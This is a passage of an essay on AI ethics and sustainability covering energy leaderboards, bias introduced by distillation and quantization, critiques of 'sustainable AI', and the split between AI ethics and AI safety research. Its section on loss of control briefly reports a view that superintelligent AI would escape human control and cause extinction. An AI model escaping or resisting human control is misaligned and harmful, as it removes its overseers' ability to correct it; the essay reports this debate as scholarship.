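In the results from December 2025, energy use depended heavily on the choice of model. For sorting text into two categories, the most efficient models used 0.22 watt-hours per 1,000 queries and the least efficient used 27.79. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, needed about 30 times more power. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 18 watt-hours per 1,000 queries with reasoning switched off and 9,462 with it on, more than 500 times as much.

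The star ratings on the AI Energy Score leaderboard are less reliable than its watt-hour figures. On the December 2025 leaderboard, Microsoft's phi-4 has one star for using 28.74 watt-hours, while Google's gemma-3-4b has four stars for using 34.39. The team tested phi-4 in February and gemma-3-4b in December, and the stars are consistent with a separate scale for each round. One very inefficient model in the December round, at 81.82 watt-hours, stretched the scale and raised the other models' ratings. The project's rules call for recalculating every rating at each update. That would put all the models on one scale, but one very inefficient model could still raise the ratings of the rest.

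The score doesn't measure bias or any other social harm, so a five-star model could still discriminate. Luccioni and Pistilli acknowledge that it also leaves out training and hardware manufacturing. They concede that "a more formal framework" for comparing AI systems' environmental, ethical and social effects is still missing. They presumably mean one that developers have adopted, because the BLOOM study had already cited SECure, a 2020 proposal for a combined social and environmental certificate.

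Luccioni has since extended the environmental half of this work. Her firm, the Sustainable AI Group, launched the *CLEER Dashboard* in September 2026 to estimate the energy use and carbon emissions of models that companies run in private data centres. Outsiders can't test these models directly, a limitation that also applies to the energy leaderboard from the University of Michigan (2026). The team therefore measured the energy use of open models on known hardware, then matched each closed model to the open ones that performed most like it. The estimates include cooling, idle capacity and the emissions from building hardware and data centres. The dashboard will later add water use, but it doesn't cover bias.

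None of these tools can show whether greater efficiency lowers total energy use, because of the rebound effect, in which people may use more computing when it becomes cheaper. Patterson and colleagues cite a study that found data centres worldwide using only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Energy use per unit of capacity had therefore fallen by more than four-fifths. Patterson and colleagues found this reassuring, since total energy use hadn't soared as expected. But the rebound effect may have caused some of the growth in capacity, and the figures can't show how much, since nobody knows how much computing people would have used if it hadn't become cheaper.

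Luccioni and colleagues want regulators to evaluate rebound effects, including changes in what people buy and do. According to the Hugging Face post, this will require new methods, perhaps from economics. A regulator could already require a company to report a model's energy use, but could not yet require a reliable estimate of the model's rebound effect.

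## Disagreements over whether and how to join the two

Luccioni and colleagues write as though ethics and sustainability mostly support each other. Other researchers have since studied the conflict between fairness and energy use that Luccioni and Bengio raised in 2019. Some critics think "sustainable AI" is a misleading goal, or want people to ask first whether to build a system at all. Others accept that AI harms the environment but think other problems matter much more.

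### Cheaper models can be less fair

In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) studied how pursuing either goal can hinder the other. They first rated nine published methods of reducing stereotypes in language models by how much energy each needs. For the method that needs the most, developers must train a new model from scratch for each stereotype. The methods that need the least adjust a finished model with a fairly simple calculation. Another method adds small trainable parts to an existing model, increasing its size by about 1%. Developers can therefore avoid much of the extra energy use if a lower-energy method works well enough.

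They then tested whether saving energy harms fairness. They used knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The student needs less energy to run. They distilled BERT into students with different numbers and sizes of layers, and repeated this with three separately trained teachers.

Hessenthaler and colleagues tested the models for stereotypes about gender, race, age and illness. One test has nearly two million sentence pairs, such as "physician bought a car" and "woman bought a car". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so a model that labels the pair a contradiction shows a bias linking physicians with men. The team concluded that distillation can make a model less fair, whereas an earlier study had suggested that compressing models might make them fairer.

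Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested quantization, another common way of making models cheaper to run. It stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, much like rounding them. The table shows their results for one quantization method, AWQ, on two models. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on a general knowledge test. The bias score measures how far the model falls back on stereotypes when the accompanying text doesn't answer the question, and a score of zero is best.

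| Bits per number | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: bias | Qwen2.5 14B: accuracy | Qwen2.5 14B: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1 | 3.8 | 79.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 5.7 | 79.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 7.0 | 78.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 74.6 | 2.2 |

At 4 bits, Llama's bias score nearly doubled while its accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias. At 3 bits, Llama's bias score more than tripled. Qwen's bias score hardly changed, even when the model lost five points of accuracy.

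Another of their tests suggests how compression can increase bias. The model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that either fit or defy a gender stereotype. Compressed models generally made more mistakes, and the accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence tended to widen, so they must have lost more accuracy on the sentences that defy the stereotype. Perhaps rounding damages a model's weaker associations first, leaving it more dependent on the common ones.

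But compression doesn't always make models worse. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that it can reduce toxic language. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which also used 13 bias benchmarks, warns that quantization may "amplify or suppress" bias unexpectedly. It also cautions that its tests reflect a Western context.

Comparing several models may also remove some of the conflict. At 4 bits, Qwen takes up about 7 gigabytes, slightly less than Llama at 8 bits, and is more accurate and less biased on these tests. Using less memory doesn't necessarily mean using less energy, and Qwen still does more arithmetic for each word. Developers can find such options only if they measure efficiency and bias together, as Luccioni and colleagues recommend.

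Ethics and sustainability are harder to reconcile in reasoning models. Marcuzzi and colleagues found these models generally fairer and less toxic than ordinary ones, but reasoning can use about 30 times more power.

Luccioni and colleagues accept that developers have to make trade-offs. They suggest that the people who will use a tool are often the best judges of these trade-offs, but they don't say how those people should decide. The suggestion also works better for bias than for emissions, because users may experience a tool's bias themselves, while people elsewhere suffer most of the climate damage. A simple rule would be to set a maximum level of bias and then choose the model that uses the least energy among those within the limit. That would put fairness before emissions, a priority that Luccioni and colleagues never endorse in the essay.

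### Objections to "sustainable AI"

*The Problem of Sustainable AI* (Schütze, 2024) rejects the goal itself. Schütze argues that its supporters treat AI as a neutral tool with faults that engineers can fix, and that they pay too little attention to the mines, data centres and badly paid workers AI depends on. In Schütze's view, they also take for granted a future full of ethical, efficient AI and find a world without AI unthinkable.

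Schütze traces this attitude to the history of business. By the early twentieth century, firms were collecting data on sales, production and the weather to predict demand and increase profits. AI continues this search for prediction and control, so "sustainable AI" would use capitalism's own methods to repair the damage capitalism has done.

The article illustrates this with a story from the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers changed the flow of the Chicago River to serve industry, which opened a route to the Great Lakes for an invasive carp. They then electrified part of the river to stop the fish. For Schütze, using AI to monitor damaged forests is a similar fix, because a forest that had stayed healthy would not need monitoring.

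Schütze accepts that AI may improve water management, energy systems and traffic, but thinks it has considerable drawbacks and that political and social solutions get too little attention. This is a stronger argument against general enthusiasm for AI than against any particular system. We can't learn from the history of data collection whether a given forest-monitoring system prevents more damage than it causes. BLOOM also fits the theory poorly, because volunteers developed it on a public supercomputer, although a company started the project.

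In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal* (2023), Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel argue that sustainable AI may be possible but that people use the label too freely. They ask whether a system is environmentally and socially sustainable to make and run, and whether its use serves environmental and social goals. A system has "thick" sustainability only if it meets every one of these four criteria that applies to it. Otherwise its sustainability is at best "thin".

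A carbon label covers a model's own emissions but not the emissions its use enables. Luccioni and colleagues cite a press estimate that a single Microsoft contract to expand oil production with AI could enable emissions equal to 640 percent of the company's carbon removal targets. A model used for that work could still get an excellent energy rating.

The essay cites both critiques but still proposes audits and public reporting. The proposal partly addresses Heilinger and colleagues' critique, because the audits would cover social effects and changes in consumption.

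Schütze quotes a complaint by Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum that the aim is always to fix AI systems and never to do without them. Audits don't resolve this complaint, because they usually start with a system that someone already wants to use. Their results could still help opponents, such as residents who need figures on energy use to argue against a data centre.

Heilinger and colleagues would withhold the label even from a system that improves in one respect and gets no worse in any other, and they suspect that no current AI would qualify. This strict standard makes greenwashing harder, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two systems that both fail it.

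Luccioni and colleagues want to restore the economic pillar of sustainability alongside the other two. Heilinger and colleagues disagree with this too. They treat the economy as a means to human and environmental welfare, and doubt that AI can be sustainable in an economy that depends on permanent growth. Luccioni and colleagues discuss rebound effects in their essay but take no position on growth.

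### Whether to build a system at all

Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, examined a German report that proposed 13 sustainability criteria for AI. They object that such a checklist leaves unclear how many criteria a system must meet, and whether a good result on one makes up for a bad result on another. The audits that Luccioni and colleagues propose leave the same questions unanswered.

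They have a deeper objection to what they call an "ethics of carefulness", which accepts AI as inevitable and tries to make it less harmful. They would rather start from what people want and ask whether a particular system is justifiable. The answer depends partly on how much AI there already is. Farming and clothing production do more damage when done on a mass scale, and checking AI systems one at a time can miss a similar combined effect.

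Bolte and colleagues illustrate a better approach with a house designed to face the sun, an example they take from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg. The house's position lets it provide warmth and light as well as shelter. Builders who wanted the cheapest house would have designed it differently. In the same way, the goals people initially choose for AI affect what they build. Bolte and colleagues hope to rescue the idea of sustainable AI, while Schütze, who also relies on Feenberg, wants to abandon it.

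Scott Robbins and van Wynsberghe give another reason to consider AI's environmental costs early. In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2022), they argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, like roads or power grids, and that hospitals, schools and governments may be locked into those costs once they depend on it.

Luccioni and colleagues come close to raising this question when they complain that developers of climate AI rarely ask whether technology can solve the problem. But none of their twelve proposals includes deciding not to build a system. They even cite Bolte and colleagues for proposing a framework to certify AI systems, although the cited article criticizes the checklist approach.

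The essay proposes audits before deployment, which could stop a harmful system from reaching the public, but only after its developers had trained it and caused the emissions. Planners normally carry out environmental impact assessments, the essay's own precedent, before construction starts, and in the United States they traditionally compare a project with the option of taking no action. Before training a model, an AI developer could likewise use estimates of its energy use and benefits to compare building it with not building it.

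Bolte and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete account of which social, economic and natural systems deserve protection. This is the hardest part to decide, and without it regulators can't yet turn their approach into a test. Refusing to build AI systems also has drawbacks. A region that goes without an AI flood-warning system, for example, saves some electricity but may leave its residents in more danger.

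### The small footprint of individual use

Some people think the environmental impact of ordinary AI use is too small to worry about. Andy Masley argued in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* (2025) that a person's chatbot use has a trivial impact compared with activities such as driving, flying and heating a home. People who feel guilty about using chatbots may neglect changes that would do far more good.

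The arithmetic supports him, since at OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, someone who asks 50 questions a day uses 17 watt-hours, much less than it takes to boil a litre of water. Including training doesn't necessarily change this conclusion, because the 50.5 tonnes of emissions from BLOOM are about what ten people cause in a year at the world average, and many more than ten people can use a model.

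But a company that answered a billion such queries a day would use 340 megawatt-hours daily, over three-quarters of the electricity that BLOOM's chips used during the model's entire training. The company also chooses its default model and where to build its data centres, and a small improvement in either choice can save more than any user could.

Masley's argument is therefore a good reason for individuals not to feel guilty. It is a weaker objection to Luccioni and colleagues, who address most of their proposals to researchers, developers and regulators.

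### Loss of control over AI

Researchers in AI safety study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and many worry most about systems that humans can no longer control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argues that the possible outcomes of superhuman AI are so extreme that people must work on making it safe before it exists. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction.

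If people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are even partly right, there is a strong case for putting that risk first. Extinction would be permanent and would prevent future generations from existing, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a certain but limited harm, such as the emissions from data centres.

Critics reply that work on extinction risk from AI takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially in marginalized communities. Luccioni made this argument in a 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. She called the focus on future existential risks a distraction from AI's current effects, including its contribution to climate change, its use of artists' and writers' work without consent, and discrimination. In *Wired* that year, she opposed an open letter, signed by her former co-author Bengio, that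 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. She wanted more transparency and accountability instead.

AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as remote. Present harms are no less real, and some of them are permanent too. If the sea covers the Maldives, for example, the residents will not get their country back. But AI causes only a small part of climate change, so this example doesn't show that AI's emissions are as dangerous as a loss of control would be.

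The 2025 essay doesn't argue against research on extinction risk. It mentions the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by 28 countries and the European Union on the risks of advanced AI, only to say that the declaration lacks sustainability considerations. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the declaration names climate and biodiversity as areas where AI could help, though it leaves out AI's own environmental footprint.

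In their essay, Luccioni and colleagues use the Brundtland definition of sustainability, which presupposes that there will be future generations. This also gives them a reason to take extinction seriously, but they don't explain why AI's emissions belong under the definition and the risk of extinction doesn't.

### Ethics and safety are further apart

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both.

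That category included 95.4% of the papers. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without much discussion, 59 combined them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in the last group.

"Disengaged" is a somewhat loaded word for this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage, but a paper on biased face recognition may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also rough. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first matched the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

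Roytburg and Miller found a similar division in who works with whom. Across 6,442 conference papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. However, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields, so many may know something about the other field.

Joining ethics to sustainability should be easier than joining ethics to AI safety. Environmental researchers and ethicists rarely deny that the other group's problem exists, and both study harms that are already happening. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that environmental inequity appeared mostly in ethics papers rather than safety papers. The main obstacles are neglect, different methods and trade-offs between fairness and energy use, many of which developers can investigate by experiment.

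Ethicists and safety researchers disagree about which dangers are likely and which should get priority for limited money and attention. No experiment on today's models can fully settle how likely a future catastrophe is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend that the two fields work on shared problems without trying to merge their communities or philosophies.

Evaluation is one such problem. Of the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three-quarters from each field discussed whether tests of AI systems support the claims people make about them. Luccioni and colleagues have the same worry about tests of bias and energy use, so safety researchers could work with them on this without first agreeing on which risk is worse.
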